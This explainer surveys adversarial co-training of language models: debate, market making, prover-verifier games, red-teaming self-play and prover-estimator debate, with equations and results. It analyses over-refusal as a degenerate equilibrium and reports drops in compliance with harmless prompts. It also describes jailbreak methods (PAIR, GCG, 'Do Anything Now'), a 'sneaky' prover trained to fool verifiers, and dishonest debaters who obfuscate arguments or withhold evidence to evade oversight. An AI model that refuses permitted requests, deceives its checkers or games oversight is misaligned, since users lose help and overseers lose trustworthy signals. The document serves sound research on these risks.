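# Stability of jointly training a question-answerer with its own adversarial probe generator

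## The answerer, the probe generator and the grader

Adversarial co-training improves a language model, the answerer, by training a second model alongside it to find its mistakes. This second model, the probe generator, produces probes, which are questions, attacks, counter-arguments or claims to check that are meant to expose faults in the answerer. A grader decides whether the answerer handled each probe successfully, and both models learn from the grader's decisions. Researchers have used this method to make chatbots harder to trick into harmful replies and to make written text more accurate. Some also propose using it to oversee models whose work people cannot check unaided, because a person may recognise a flaw once another model points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

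Joint training is appealing because nobody has to list the faults in advance. But each model's objective depends on the other model, so an improvement in one changes what the other has to do. Training may not converge, and if it does, the result may not be useful.

The oversight version goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In their game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the winner, and each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In an idealised setting, where the judge is any fast algorithm and both sides play optimally, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the large class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. That result doesn't show that training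 will reach optimal play. Irving and colleagues separately hoped that self-play (training a model against copies of itself) would find an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone, and would stay near it. They also described how this might fail: agents learn to be honest, lose the skill of answering dishonest arguments, and then lose when an opponent's play fluctuates towards dishonesty. In their one experiment, agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They left debates in language to later work.

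### One training step

A training step usually samples a context, generates a probe, answers it, grades the answer, and then updates both models. The biography-writing task in *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, 2025) illustrates these parts.

The answerer is told to write a short biography of a named person and produces several drafts. The probe generator, here called the critic, reads a draft and names one claim in it that is likely to be false, such as the year of a marriage. The grader is FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, which confirms that the claim appears in the draft and compares it with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the answerer 0, and if it is correct, the rewards are reversed. Both models then update. The answerer's drafts that passed the check become more probable relative to those that failed. The critic proposes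 four claims per draft, and its update shifts it towards the ones that were real errors.

In this example, the answer comes before the probe because the critic needs a text to attack. When the probe is a question or a malicious request, the probe comes before the answer, and the rest of the step is the same.

### The objective

Let $s$ be an instruction from a distribution $\mathcal{S}$, and let $a$ be the text that the answerer $\pi$ writes for it. Let $\mathcal{C}(s)$ be the set of everything that has to be right about such a text, and $c$ one item in that set. The grader computes $R(s,a,c)$, which is 1 if $a$ satisfies $c$ and 0 if it does not. A biography is fully correct only if $R=1$ for every $c$, which is the same as saying that the smallest value of $R$ over $\mathcal{C}(s)$ is 1. Nobody can afford to search the whole set for that smallest value, and for some tasks (all possible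 inputs to a program, for example) the set is infinite. So a probe generator $\rho$, which reads $s$ and $a$ and outputs a $c$, stands in for the search:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\rho}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the random draws written beneath it. This is a minimax problem in which the probe generator minimizes the average reward, and the answerer maximizes the lowest average reward that the probe generator can force.

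The substitution is exact only if the probe generator is perfect. With a weaker one, the reward overstates how good the answers are, sometimes by a lot. In RLAC's tests, an eight-sentence biography from the untrained answerer, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, contained on average about 22.5 correct claims and 12 false ones. A critic that picked claims at random would catch a false one about a third of the time, so the answerer would receive an average reward near 0.65. A perfect critic would find an error in every draft that had one, and the same drafts would receive zero. The answerer's score therefore depends heavily on how good the critic is at that point in training. A small effect of this kind appeared in the real runs, where factual accuracy slipped from 0.653 to 0.641 while the critic was still picking out trivial or imaginary mistakes, and only later climbed to 0.889.

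Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the quantity inside the minimax problem, where $\theta$ stands for the answerer's parameters and $\phi$ for the probe generator's. When a model trains on fixed data, its objective depends on $\theta$ alone, so each step improves, at least roughly, the same function as the previous step, and the training curve is a fair record of progress. In co-training, the answerer improves $J(\cdot,\phi)$ for the current $\phi$, then $\phi$ changes, and the next step works on a different function. Suppose the probe generator has become good at spotting wrong dates. The answerer can respond by getting dates right or by leaving them out. Either way, the probe generator is no longer rewarded for its skill with dates, and its next updates move it towards other details, such as job titles. If it moves far enough, nothing in the reward keeps the answerer careful about dates. Training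 curves are also harder to interpret, because a probe generator that keeps succeeding half the time may mean that both models are improving or that neither is.

In red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, developers commonly train an attacker against a frozen model, patch the model against the attacks they find, and repeat. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that the attacker overfits to exploits that soon become obsolete, while the defence lags behind the attacks. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, add that a fixed set of training preferences leaves a model vulnerable to any attack absent from the set. Both groups instead update the attacker and defender in the same training run.

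### How five schemes fill the roles

| Scheme | Answerer | Probe generator | Grader | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A debater defending its answer | The opposing debater | A human judge, or a model that predicts the judge | Yes |
| Market making | A model predicting what a person will finally believe | A model writing arguments that shift the prediction | The person, after reading the arguments | No |
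| Prover-verifier game | A "helpful" prover writing correct solutions | A "sneaky" prover writing convincing wrong ones | A smaller verifier model, plus known answers | No |
| Red-teaming self-play | A defender replying to requests | An attacker rewriting requests | A reward model, safety classifier or model judge | Depends on the design |
| Challenger-solver training | A solver | A challenger writing problems | A program, a source document or a majority vote | No |

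A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in the biography example. Debate is zero-sum by construction. The core of the game in Liu and colleagues' paper is also zero-sum: a reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender maximises this score while the attacker minimises it. Their working version adds small rewards for correct formatting and for rewrites that keep the original intent, so the two sides' rewards no longer sum exactly to zero.

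Paulus and colleagues think that safety training should not be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign flipped, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful reply nor a safe one. Gibberish is too easy to elicit and teaches the defender little. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender confuses harmful and harmless requests, either by complying with a harmful one or by deflecting a harmless one.

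Challenger-solver training departs further from pure opposition. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward rules of several such systems. In R-Zero, one of these systems, the challenger's reward is $1-2\,|p-\tfrac12|$ minus a penalty for repetition, where $p$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward peaks when the solver is right half the time and falls to zero when it always fails.

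The prover-verifier game fits the table less neatly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train one model to play two provers on school mathematics. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that do. The sneaky prover's probes target the grader and affect the answerer only indirectly, by making the verifier harder to fool. The verifier is rewarded for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so it and the helpful prover can both gain at once. Market making also separates the objectives, rewarding the predictor for accuracy and the adversary for moving the prediction. Evan Hubinger acknowledges in his original post, *AI safety via market making*, that the adversary has a "highly unstable objective". Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) have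 since tried the procedure in *From Competition to Coordination*, using prompted models without any training.

Some graders in the table are much more trustworthy than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves "verifier" for checkers with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and uses "judge" for learned or prompted ones. By that usage, Kirchner and colleagues' verifier is a judge. The distinction matters because, in the research on self-improving systems that the paper surveys, stronger checking signals go with stronger demonstrated improvement.

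### How the models learn from a grade

Sampled text is discrete, so a grade cannot send a gradient back through the words of an answer. Reinforcement learning works around this. It treats the language model as a policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, a probability for each output $y$ given an input $x$, samples some outputs, and raises the probability of those that scored well. The policy gradient makes this precise. For a reward $r(x,y)$ and a baseline $b(x)$ that does not depend on the sampled output,

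$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Training makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and the others less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an established algorithm, trains an extra network to supply the baseline. That network is also called a "critic", but it is unrelated to the critic that looks for false claims.

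Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, drops the extra network. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. For each input it samples a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and gives output $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight answers to a question are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move an output's probability far from its previous value in a single batch.

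If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the reward then contributes no gradient. The answerer therefore learns nothing from a probe it always passes or always fails, so its rate of learning depends on which probes the generator produces.

Not every scheme uses GRPO. RLAC and Paulus and colleagues rely on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs, a winner and a loser, and raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The remaining ingredient is one that both families share, usually as an explicit term in GRPO and built into the loss in DPO. It is the KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

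$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

For a fixed reward this problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as the reference policy tilted towards high-reward responses. A smaller coefficient $\beta$ gives a stronger tilt. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, but one has reward 1 and the other reward 0, the optimal policy favours the first by about 2.7 to 1 at $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$. According to the same work, training without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward model.

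In co-training, each model can have its own KL penalty. Paulus and colleagues do this, partly to keep both models' text readable. But the reward in the formula now depends on the other model, so the tilted optimum shifts whenever the other model changes. The penalty also counteracts the tendency towards a few favoured outputs without removing it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes that tendency to the goal of maximising expected reward.

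### How training fails

Yu and colleagues observe that systems such as R-Zero often plateau early, and that their performance may even decline with more training. Across the schemes, five kinds of failure recur:

- Cycling: the models return to earlier strategies instead of settling, and old faults reappear.
- Mode collapse: the probe generator produces only a few kinds of probe, as when Liu and colleagues' attacker, facing a frozen defender, kept returning to "disinformation campaign".
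- Useless equilibrium: training settles on answers that survive every probe and help nobody, such as a refusal of every request.
- Invalid probes: the probe generator earns reward without exposing a fault, for instance with a problem that has no correct answer.
- A generator that stops learning: its probes all succeed or all fail, its rewards are equal, and the update vanishes.

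## Setting the payoffs so that the equilibrium is worth reaching

Unlike the other failures, a useless equilibrium can arise even when the optimisation works correctly. Training can converge smoothly to the point that game theory predicts and still leave an answerer that refuses every request. Whether the equilibrium is useful depends on each model's payoffs and on which model has to commit to a strategy first.

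### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

Write $V(\pi,\rho)$ for the answerer's average payoff when answerer $\pi$ faces probe generator $\rho$, and suppose the game is zero-sum, so that the generator receives $-V$. A pair $(\pi^*,\rho^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$V(\pi,\rho^*)\;\le\;V(\pi^*,\rho^*)\;\le\;V(\pi^*,\rho)\qquad\text{for every }\pi\text{ and }\rho.$$

The left-hand inequality means that the answerer cannot gain by changing alone, and the right-hand one means the same for the generator.

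In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the follower will see it and play a best response. If the answerer leads, it solves $\max_\pi\min_\rho V$, the objective in the biography example. If the generator leads, it solves $\min_\rho\max_\pi V$.

The order in which the two models commit to a strategy can matter. Suppose an answerer has time to check only the dates or only the job titles in a biography, and the generator can attack either. The answerer earns 1 if it checked the detail under attack and 0 otherwise. If the answerer commits first, the generator attacks the other detail and the answerer earns 0, but if the generator commits first, the answerer earns 1. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, because the losing side can always gain by switching. If both sides instead choose by tossing a fair coin, the answerer earns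 ½ on average, whichever side commits first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that order stops mattering in every finite zero-sum game once both sides can randomise. The order matters again when the payoffs do not sum to zero, or when the models cannot represent the random mixtures they would need.

### Why refusing everything can be an equilibrium

Consider a generator that sends either harmful or benign requests, and an answerer that either refuses everything or answers with care, which means declining harmful requests and helping with benign ones. The answerer's payoffs are:

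| | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with care | 0 | 1 |

The generator receives the negative of each entry. A benign request earns it −1 against a careful answerer, so it sends only harmful ones, and then a careful answerer and one that always refuses both score 0. Always refusing is now part of a Nash equilibrium, because the answerer gains nothing by switching to care and the generator gains nothing by switching to benign requests. Answering with care is also part of an equilibrium, as is every random mixture of the two strategies. Making the answerer move first doesn't help, because both strategies have the same worst case.

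Let $c$ be the probability that the answerer takes care and $q$ the probability that the request is benign. Then $V=cq$. The answerer's gain from a small increase in $c$ is proportional to $q$, and the generator's gain from lowering $q$ is proportional to $c$. So whenever $c>0$, the generator makes fewer benign requests, which reduces the answerer's gain from taking care. If $q$ reaches zero while $c$ is 0.3, training stops and the answerer remains careful 30% of the time.

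The remedy is to make a fixed share $m$ of the training requests benign, whatever the generator does. The payoff then becomes $V=mc+(1-m)cq$, and the incentive to answer with care never falls below $m$. With half the requests benign, always refusing earns 0 and answering with care earns at least ½. In the only remaining equilibrium, the answerer takes care and the generator sends harmful requests.

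In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of the problem for the red-teaming game of Liu and colleagues, who had proved that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt. La Malfa and colleagues ask what else such a defender might do, assuming that an unsafe reply earns −1, a safe one at least 0, and a refusal exactly 0 whatever the prompt. Always refusing is then a best response to any attacker whose prompts make it impossible for the defender to average more than 0.

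La Malfa and colleagues describe such an attacker by starting from a reference attacker that already concentrates on those prompts and letting the real one differ from it by a total variation distance of at most $\delta$ (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). The defender's best achievable payoff can then rise by at most $2\delta$. That bound alone doesn't keep the payoff at zero, so they add the condition that it stays there.

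The opposite of the refuser is what La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle, a defender that gives the best possible safe reply to every prompt. An attacker facing an oracle sends only malicious prompts, since any other prompt would give the defender a positive reward. If the attacker is free to do this, the refuser and the oracle both earn zero, although La Malfa and colleagues present them as the lower and upper extremes of the defender's payoff. The small table suggests this result, and it follows from the fact that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value. The payoff therefore doesn't reflect that the oracle is far more useful.

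In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' system, the attacker rewrites requests from a dataset, half of which are benign. La Malfa and colleagues drop these starting requests from the formal game "without loss of generality". That seems wrong for this result, because an attacker that has to keep benign requests benign cannot drive their share to zero.

In the original experiments, Self-RedTeam lowered compliance by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points across three sizes of Qwen2.5 on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming wording (such as how to kill a Linux process). But when Paulus and colleagues ran the same method on Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmless prompts from WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 72.8%. Mixing in benign requests rules out total refusal as an equilibrium, but a model can still refuse far too much.

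### Paying the attacker for confusion

AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' system from December 2025, changes the payoffs and also fixes the mix of requests. Each round starts with a seed request from a dataset, labelled harmful or benign. The attacker writes two versions of the seed, the defender writes two replies to each version, and a language model compares the results in pairs. For a harmful seed, the winning reply is the one that better deflects the request towards safe, related information, and the winning version is the one that drew more compliance. For a benign seed the criteria swap, so the defender should comply and the attacker tries to provoke a deflection. A version that keeps the seed's meaning automatically beats one that changes it.

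These rules penalize refusing everything, since the attacker cannot choose the labels. They also remove the attacker's reward for drawing out gibberish.

Paulus and colleagues also argue that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They reason that with a KL penalty on each side, the defender has one best distribution of replies to each rewritten request, whatever the attacker does. Given those replies, the attacker has one best distribution of rewrites for each seed. This assumes that every probability can be adjusted freely, which isn't true in a neural network. In their derivation, they also let the best reply depend on the seed and its label, neither of which the defender sees. If the same wording can come from a harmful seed or a benign one, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, which contradicts the claim that the defender's best replies are independent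 of the attacker.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. All figures are percentages. Lower is better in the first three rows and higher in the rest.

| | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
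| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Compliance, harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Compliance, harmless XSTest prompts | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard (general usefulness) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

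On Qwen, this is a large gain in safety with a small drawback. The Llama result is more mixed. Paulus and colleagues describe compliance as slightly decreased, but the Llama defender stopped complying with nearly a third of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which the payoffs were supposed to discourage. However, it complied with more XSTest prompts than the original model did.

The evaluation also included attacks that adapt to the model being attacked. PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original Qwen and 7.2% of the time against the AdvGame version. GCG, which searches for unreadable strings of characters, still succeeded against the AdvGame version 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). The KL penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to natural language, so training rarely exposed the defender to such strings.

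It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the payoffs, because none of the ablations that Paulus and colleagues list restores zero-sum payoffs without changing anything else. The variant closest to Self-RedTeam trains with GRPO on numerical scores and differs mainly in its payoffs and in giving the attacker and defender separate weights. On Qwen, it cut successful HarmBench attacks only from 16.8% to 14.9%, but it cut successful WildJailbreak attacks from 41.1% to 22.3%. In the full system, replacing pairwise comparisons with separate scores raised the HarmBench figure from 4.7% to 14.1%. Sampling from the current models instead of a running average of their weights raised it to 19.9%.

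### Who commits first in a prover-verifier game

In a prover-verifier game, the wrong order of play can remove any reason to communicate. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games for yes-or-no questions, and Kirchner and colleagues adapted them to school mathematics three years later. A weak but trusted verifier tries to answer correctly, while a stronger prover sends it a message arguing for "yes", whatever the truth. The prover is therefore helping when the answer is yes, and probing the verifier for faults when the answer is no.

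The verifier's way of checking messages should be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Let $v(x,z)$ be the probability that the verifier gives to "yes" after seeing question $x$ and message $z$. The prover's loss is $-\log v(x,z)$, and the verifier's loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The two losses are equal when the answer is yes and move in opposite directions when it is no, so the game isn't zero-sum.

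Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and when the question becomes known. In four of them, the verifier sees the question before it picks its strategy. It can then always say "yes" or always say "no", whichever is right for that question, so it has no incentive to learn how to check anything. These versions leave out a real constraint on training because they don't require a model to learn one strategy for many questions.

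If the prover commits first and the question comes last, the prover does best by hiding the truth. Take the case where yes and no are equally likely and the verifier can see only the message. Once the prover has committed, the verifier's best response is to report $p(z)$, the true probability of "yes" given message $z$. The function $-\log$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(z)]\;\ge\;-\log\mathbb{E}[p(z)]\;=\;\log 2\;\approx\;0.69.$$

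The prover reaches this minimum only if $p(z)=\tfrac12$ for every message it sends, which means its messages carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If the prover sent honest messages, the verifier would give "yes" a probability of zero whenever the answer was no, and the prover's loss would be infinite.

When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies simultaneously, before the question arrives, a complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But a prover that sends noise and a verifier that ignores all messages also form a Nash equilibrium, because neither can start a useful protocol alone.

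In the remaining two versions, the verifier commits first, without knowing the question, and all the equilibria are complete and sound. For example, the verifier might commit to accepting a message only if it names a location in an image where the disputed object appears. The prover's best response is then to name the right location whenever there is one. A verifier that anticipates this has no reason to choose a rule that accepts false proofs or ignores true ones.

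Anil and colleagues nevertheless trained the simultaneous game, because computing how a follower would respond to each change in the leader takes a lot of computation. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so they looked for a Nash equilibrium and then tested whether it was verifier-first. They froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or optimised its messages directly. In one task the verifier had to name the colour of a plus sign in a ten-by-ten image while seeing only part of the image. Its specificity, the share of false claims it rejected, was 1.0 against the strengthened prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 on both. (The table's caption calls this score specificity but the table itself labels it precision, which could not be zero here because the same verifier accepted every true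 claim.) The cooperative verifier had learned to accept its prover's messages without checking them, because checking had never been necessary during training.

Kirchner and colleagues also make the verifier the leader, but they require only that no sneaky prover *from the same model family* be able to fool it. That is easier to test than soundness against every possible prover, but it offers no assurance against a stronger family. Their definition also requires the prover to be both correct and convincing. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates these requirements by keeping a solver fixed and training a translator to turn the solver's work into a checkable proof of the same answer, right or wrong. The translator can then give a checkable proof where the solver is right, even if the solver fails on other problems.

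### Market making and its fixed point

Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* pays the adversary for changing a prediction, in either direction. For a yes-or-no question, one training episode runs as follows:

1. The predictor estimates the probability $p_0$ that a person will answer yes at the end of the episode.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible.
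3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new estimate, $p_1$.
4. The exchange repeats until the estimate stops moving or the steps run out.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The predictor's loss at each step measures how poorly its estimate predicted the person's final view. The adversary's reward is the size of the change in that estimate, $|p_{t+1}-p_t|$. Suppose the question is whether a biography is accurate, and the predictor starts at 0.8. The adversary points out that the wedding date falls before the bride's birth, the estimate drops to 0.1, and the adversary receives a reward of 0.7. If the person also ends at 0.1, the predictor incurs a loss for its opening estimate of 0.8. With training, it should open near 0.1, leaving little reward for the adversary.

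At the fixed point, no argument the adversary can find moves the prediction. Hubinger compares this to a market where a trader can influence the event being traded. The price is stable only when the trader can no longer profit by changing the odds. The predictor's estimate should therefore equal what the person would think after hearing every relevant argument, even though nobody has presented them all. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

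The adversary has to be myopic, meaning it cares only about the reward for its current step. Otherwise it could gain by releasing information slowly. Suppose there are three pieces of evidence for "yes" and three for "no", each piece multiplies or divides the odds by three, and the predictor takes them at face value. From even odds, a myopic adversary presents all the evidence for one side, moving the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.96, and then all the evidence for the other, moving it back. It earns about 0.93 in two steps. An adversary that plans ahead can alternate single pieces, moving the estimate between 0.5 and 0.75 six times, and earn 1.5. The person then sees less of the evidence if the episode ends early. Hubinger also thinks myopia over one step would be easier to verify than myopia over a whole episode, because an overseer would only need to detect whether the model plans ahead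 at all. Gho and colleagues allow for agents that cannot see past information, which limits planning more directly.

Myopia does not make the fixed point stable. Once the predictor anticipates every argument, the adversary earns nothing whatever it writes, so its reward no longer keeps it producing the arguments that made the prediction accurate. If it begins to leave some of them out, the person's final view shifts, the predictor's target changes, and the adversary can earn rewards again. The view predicted at the fixed point may also be false, since, as Hubinger acknowledges, a person might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He suggests letting the adversary question and inspect earlier copies of itself, so that it can earn a reward by exposing its own lies.

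### Prover-estimator debate

Debate can break a hard question into smaller ones until a person can judge one of them directly. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into parts that nobody can check. Suppose $x$ is the product of two large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that $x$ is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. Finding a false one would require factoring $x$, which may be infeasible, so an honest opponent that must challenge one range will usually pick one that contains no factor. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments with human debaters.

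*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the opponent an easier job. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into $q$ subclaims, and the estimator only has to assign probabilities to them. The prover then picks one subclaim and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. In the next round, the prover splits that subclaim into smaller claims, and the estimator's probabilities for these imply a new probability for the subclaim. If the estimator first gave 0.9 and its new probabilities imply 0.4, the prover earns 0.5 times the round's stake if it said "too high" and loses the same amount if it said "too low". In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover also earns a small opening reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's initial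 probability. The game is zero-sum, so the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the factoring example, suppose one range contains a factor and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each "no factor here" claim a probability of 0.9. A prover that picks a range at random and says "too low" gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

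The main theorem has two halves, for a debate of $d$ rounds below the top level and a number $\rho$ that measures how fragile the argument is (here $\rho$ no longer stands for the probe generator):

- Completeness: if the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, it can earn at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ on average against any estimator.
- Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that holds the prover's average payoff to at most $\Pr[\text{prover's answer is correct}]/\rho^{\,d+1}$ plus a small error.

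The completeness proof relies on stakes that grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. An estimator that lies must eventually contradict itself or face the human judge, and the honest prover then gains more than it lost in all the earlier rounds.

Stability limits how much errors can grow as they pass up the argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the claim above them is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. Overturning the majority requires discrediting a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study fails with probability ¼ and the majority flips every time, so $\rho=4$. Without stability, an estimator could be badly wrong about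 a claim but almost right about each of its parts, leaving the prover almost no error to point to.

This definition corrects one in an earlier preprint, which defined stability through conditional probabilities and had a wrong main theorem as a result. Under the corrected definition, every argument with $q$ subclaims is at least $q$-stable, because the chance that any of them is wrong is at most $q\epsilon$. The definition therefore allows a proof that needs every step to be right, but gives it the worst value of $\rho$. With ten subclaims and five rounds, choosing subclaims at random would expose a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. Training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal at $\rho=4$, but has no advantage over random choice at $\rho=10$.

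The answers are correct at a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads. The same order made Anil and colleagues' game fail, but the payoffs are different here. The prover gains nothing by hiding the truth, because the estimator can keep the prover's payoff roughly proportional to how often the prover's answers are correct. The prover has to lead because the proof builds the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which requires a prover whose strategy stays fixed.

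The conditions are demanding. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, guaranteeing that the prover is right more than 95% of the time requires its arguments to be answerable and stable on all but about two questions in a million. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so it can't be used as a training method.

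When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the original version for other researchers, Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should change many minds about obfuscation. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as completeness, which requires telling honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones when both are long and fragile. A protocol can be sound by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, and Barnes did not think this one solved the examples in the 2020 post. Irving agreed, and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought the result should still be significant news to anyone who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness.

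Irving added in the same exchange that the estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows, which is plausible if both are copies of one model but fails if the prover is much stronger. How often honest provers can find stable arguments is an empirical question. To study it, Pfau proposed debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so checking each step would not settle the question, and the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural.

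## Choosing what to train: a frozen generator, a separate one, or one model in both roles

Developers can freeze the probe generator, train it as a separate model, or have one model play both roles under different instructions. Freezing the generator takes the fewest resources, but the generator then can't adapt to the answerer, which may learn to get past it without getting better at the task. A separately trained generator can adapt, but developers have to train and store two models. Using one model for both roles takes less memory, but every update to the answerer also changes the generator.

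### A frozen critic against a trained one

*RLAC* tests the first two options side by side. Its answerer and critic start as copies of the same model and have separate weights from then on. Each round has three steps:

1. The answerer writes several outputs for each instruction (ten biographies or eight programs).
2. The critic names one likely fault in each output and the grader checks it. Outputs that pass become winners, and the others become losers.
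3. The critic also proposes several faults for the same output (four for a biography, two for a program). Real faults become winners. The losers are accusations that turn out to be wrong or that refer to something the output doesn't contain.

Both models then train with DPO. For a winner $a^+$ and a loser $a^-$ written for the same instruction $s$, the answerer's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right),$$

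where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser, compared with the reference model. The critic's loss has the same form, with proposed faults in place of outputs. Leaving out the critic's update gives the frozen version.

The biography task used 120 people for training and 50 for testing. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, the full RLAC method reached a factual accuracy of 0.889. FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, reached 0.867 but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. Training against ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each text one overall score, reached 0.723.

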